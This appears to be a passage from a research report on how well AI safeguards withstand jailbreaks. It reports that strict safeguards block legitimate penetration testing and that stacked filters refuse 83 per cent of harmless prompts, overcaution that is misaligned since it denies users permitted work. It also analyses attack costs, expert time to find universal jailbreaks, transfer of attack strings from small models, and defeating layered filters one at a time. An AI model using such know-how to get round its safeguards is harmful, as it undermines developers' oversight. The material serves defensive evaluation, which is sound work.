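| New attacks | Poor if the attacker keeps searching | None, unless the attack resembles an entry | Varies: most published filters failed, a few systems held for days | Limited: new ordinary-language attacks on Gemini 2.5 worked 41 to 95% of the time |
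| Cost before deployment | High: about nine times the computation per training update for images | Low to moderate: collecting and checking entries | Moderate: training detectors and paying testers | Moderate to high, and it recurs |
| Cost per input | None, unless the model reasons for longer | Milliseconds, or seconds if a language model checks the match | About 1 to 24% of the model's running cost in Anthropic's systems | None after retraining, 2 to 518 times the computing time for per-picture adjustments |
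| Time to recover | Until the next trained version | Short: a few new entries, once somebody reports the attack | Seconds to refuse or ban, hours to weeks to update | Until the next change that happens to remove the mistake |
| Harm to ordinary use | About 8 points of accuracy on CIFAR-10, little measured loss for Gemini | Small with strict matching, larger with loose matching | Few refusals overall, many in biology and security | Usually small in tests |
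| Works once weights are public | Partly: the training stays in the copy, but its holder can retrain it | No: the holder can remove the table | No: the holder can remove the detector | No: a downloaded copy stops changing |

Current models still resist known attacks better than new ones. AIS's *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) tested four families of automated attack on 7,826 harmful requests. Fixed disguises almost never worked, and most successes came from attacks that adapted to the model's replies.

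Strict safeguards also hinder legitimate security work. Anthropic expects Fable 5's safeguards to block penetration testing, in which security staff attack their own organisation's systems with permission, until the company can better limit access to people it trusts. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the safeguards on its strongest GPT-5.6 model, Sol, block about ten times as much potentially harmful cyber activity as those on earlier models, and acknowledges that they inconvenience harmless users. OpenAI lets vetted security researchers apply for looser limits, which avoids some false alarms but requires identity checks.

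### Stopping attacks in advance or repairing them faster

A simple model puts prevention and repair on the same scale. Suppose that new attack types that work against a system arrive at random at an average rate r, and that each stays open for a time t. The types open at any moment are those that arrived within the last t, so on average there are r × t of them. For random arrivals, the chance that none is open is exp(−rt), which gives

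chance that at least one type is open = 1 − exp(−rt)

The illustrative numbers below are for a 30-day month with two new types, and then for the same month if advance hardening or in-house search removes half of them.

| New types that work | 30-day repair | 3-day repair |
|---|---|---|
| Two a month | 86% | 18% |
| One a month | 63% | 10% |

Only the product rt matters, so halving the number of new types helps as much as halving the repair time. Cutting the repair time from 30 days to 3 helps as much as training that stops nine out of ten new types.

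The model assumes that types arrive independently at a constant rate, that the operator notices each one immediately, that repairs last, and that all types are equally dangerous. The assumption about noticing matters most. Suppose one type in ten goes unnoticed and stays open. After a year, an average of 24 types have arrived and 2.4 of them are open and unnoticed. Even if the operator repairs all the others instantly, the chance that at least one type is open is 91 per cent. Halving the number of new types and repairing the noticed ones in three days lowers that chance to 72 per cent. Hardening may stop some of the attacks that nobody notices, but faster repair does not.

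Developers can repair flaws quickly when somebody reports them. The law firm Burges Salmon describes how the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing body, found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI system that carries out tasks for its user. OpenAI deployed fixes within one business day. In the model, if two new types of attack appear each month and each repair takes one day, the chance of exposure is 6 per cent. The ChatGPT Agent case was favourable, however, because the people who found the flaws reported them, and the attack relied partly on conventional software bugs, which are easier to patch than a model's behaviour.

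OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100 graphics processor to search in-house for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6. With the best one it found, the model completed 10 per cent of the tasks in a cybersecurity benchmark despite the safeguards, and this fell to zero after OpenAI changed the safeguards further. But the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), another government testing body, found universal jailbreaks in every round of its own tests of GPT-5.6. The search clearly removed one attack, but we can't tell from these results what share of all workable types of attack it removed, so the "half" in the table is only an assumption.

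### Counting the attacker's cost

The exposure model leaves out how much compute it takes to use an open attack. Most tests leave this out too, because they report success after a fixed number of queries, even though preparing one query can take one model run or more than a hundred. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) counts arithmetic operations instead of queries.

Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, so a model with 8 billion parameters uses about 4 trillion operations to write 250 tokens. The total for an attack also includes any gradient calculations, any second model that rewrites the attacker's prompts, and the judge that checks whether an answer is harmful. Ehghaghi and colleagues plot the share of harmful requests that have succeeded at each average number of operations per request.

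Two measures summarise each curve: the computation needed before half the requests succeed, and the average risk gained per unit of computation. The second is useful when an attack never succeeds on half the requests. Against one model, neither a gradient attack nor an attack by a second language model reached that level, but the language model's attack gained seven times as much risk per unit of computation.

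The table gives the computation needed to reach one half, in trillions of operations per request. The last column is for an attack that uses ready-made disguises.

| Target model | Gradient attack | Second language model | Ready-made disguises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 20.0 | 15.5 | 8.2 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 399.7 | 38.9 | 22.8 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | Not reached | 31.3 | 21.2 |
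| The same with extra safety training | 189.0 | 44.8 | 24.5 |

An attacker can choose the method that takes the least effort, so the lowest number in each row matters most. The gradient attack took 20 times as much effort on the larger Qwen2.5 model, but the easiest attack took only 2.8 times as much. Extra safety training on Qwen3 increased the effort needed for the easiest attack by about 16 per cent and made the gradient attack much more effective. Ehghaghi and colleagues attribute this to training on attacks in ordinary language, which look nothing like the strings that a gradient search produces.

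Average results can also obscure weaker protection against particular kinds of harm. The computation needed to attack the safety-trained model varied about fivefold between kinds of harm, with harassment requiring the most and cybercrime the least. An attacker can sometimes reduce the computation needed by searching on a small model and reusing the result. Strings found on the smallest Qwen2.5 model worked for 15 per cent of requests to an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, but further searching hardly raised that share.

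All these attacks needed little computing time. Running the gradient attack on 200 requests took 3 to 10 hours on one graphics processor, or at most three minutes per request, and the other attacks took an hour or less in total. The tests used small open models, allowed at most ten queries per request and included no attack designed around a particular defence. They are therefore weak evidence of how much effort it would take to attack a well-guarded commercial system, where the scarce resource may be a skilled person's time.

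### How long do experts need?

UK AISI has measured how much expert time it takes to find a universal jailbreak. Some of the measurements below come from its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), and others from *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by institute member Davies (2025). OpenAI published the GPT-5.5 result in April 2026 and the GPT-5.6 result in July.

| System | Forbidden subject | Expert time | Source |
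|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier of two systems released six months apart | Biological misuse | 10 minutes | UK AISI |
| Later of the two | Biological misuse | Over 7 hours | UK AISI |
| A single model | Biological misuse | About 5 hours | Davies |
| The same model | Other harmful content | About 10 minutes | Davies |
| GPT-5.5 | Cyberattacks | 6 hours | OpenAI |
| GPT-5.6 | Cyberattacks | Often within hours | OpenAI |

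The roughly fortyfold increase between the first two rows is progress, but it applies only to one pair of systems and one of the most heavily defended subject areas. UK AISI found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. A model's general ability explained only about 10 per cent of the variation in robustness, and UK AISI concluded that the developer's effort on safeguards mattered more. Davies estimates that models with public weights are about 15 times easier to break.

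Outsiders would probably need longer than these experts did. For earlier tests, OpenAI gave UK AISI unreleased prototypes, internal policy documents and the reasoning of its safety monitors, and switched off some protections so the testers could examine others separately. In the GPT-5.6 tests, the experts could also see immediately how the classifiers had labelled each attempt. Real attackers lack this information and risk losing their accounts. UK AISI expects a novice to take far longer to develop an attack like the seven-hour one.

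Only one person has to find a jailbreak for many others to use it. If an expert spends seven hours on a jailbreak and 1,000 people then use it, the effort averages about 25 seconds per person. A quick repair limits how many people can use the jailbreak, so a system that takes seven hours to break and a day to repair may be safer than one that takes 20 hours to break and a month to repair.

The times also apply only to the versions tested. OpenAI changed GPT-5.5's safeguards after the six-hour attack, but a configuration error prevented UK AISI from checking the final version. By September 2026, OpenAI had reported that a newer model, Astra, refused 91.5 per cent of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The gain is large, but fixed tests don't measure how long an expert would need to find a new attack.

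### When do combined defences multiply?

Most large developers combine several defences, so that one can stop what another misses. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sets out the arithmetic behind this. If the layers fail independently, the share of attacks that gets through is the product of their miss rates. Two layers that each miss 10 per cent would together miss 1 per cent. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the formula for two layers that may fail together:

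share passing both = p₁p₂ + ρ × √( p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂) )

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two layers' miss rates and ρ is the correlation between their failures. If each layer misses 10 per cent of attacks and the correlation is 0.5, then 5.5 per cent of attacks pass both layers. A correlation of 1 raises this to 10 per cent, so the second layer adds no protection.

Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven layers of defence around Vicuna-7B, a small open language model. Without them, their main attack succeeded 74 per cent of the time. A separate classifier with 8 billion parameters reduced this to 3 per cent. Another layer, which checks whether small changes to the prompt alter the answer, reduced it to 65 per cent, and the other five made no clear difference. The classifier therefore provided almost all the protection, but a different attack got past it 19 per cent of the time. A filter for improbable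 text, also one of the seven layers, blocked every prompt that ended in a random-looking string but none of 100 fluent prompts.

The experiment can't show whether the layers share weaknesses of their own. When the researchers attacked each layer separately, the same harmful requests tended to get through, with correlations of 0.49 to 0.65 between pairs of layers that excluded the strong classifier. But two runs of the attack on the undefended model had a correlation of 0.62, so much of the overlap arises because some harmful answers are easier to obtain whatever the defence.

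Attacks on individual layers also use different prompts, and one layer may catch a prompt designed to get past another. The only reliable test is to attack the whole system. When Alotaibi and Ahmed did this, more attacks succeeded than predicted from the single-layer results, in every comparison precise enough to tell. The full set of layers also refused 83 per cent of harmless test prompts, compared with a predicted 60 per cent, even though they had set each adjustable filter to block only 1 per cent of a separate collection of ordinary instructions.

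Models from different companies don't necessarily fail independently. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) cites earlier work in which two companies' models usually gave the same wrong answer when both made a mistake. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment by Nogueira and colleagues in which twelve models wrote programs for 224 problems. Programs by different models failed the same tests far more often than expected by chance. A majority vote of five programs improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have if the programs had failed independently.

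Even layers that fail independently protect much less if the attacker can defeat them one at a time. Suppose each of three layers lets through one attempt in 100. An attacker who learns only that an attempt failed needs about a million tries to pass all three at once. If the system reveals which layer blocked the attempt, and a trick that beats one layer keeps working while the attacker changes the rest, the attacker needs only about 300. Operators therefore have good reason to give the same refusal whichever layer blocked the attempt.

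A single attack can defeat all the layers if they depend on recognising the same thing. For example, a capable model may correctly interpret a disguised request that none of its weaker monitors can decode. Layers are more likely to fail independently if they restrict different things, such as the information stored in the model, its outputs, the actions the surrounding program permits and the number of requests an account can make.

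Some combinations of this kind still offer protection after a developer releases a model's weights. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) combined filtering dangerous material out of the training data with circuit breaking, which trains a model to disrupt its own processing of harmful requests. The combination resisted attacks that supplied some of the missing knowledge as examples in the prompt better than data filtering alone did. It also better resisted attacks on the model's internal activations. Adding circuit breaking helped only slightly, if at all, against people who retrained the model.
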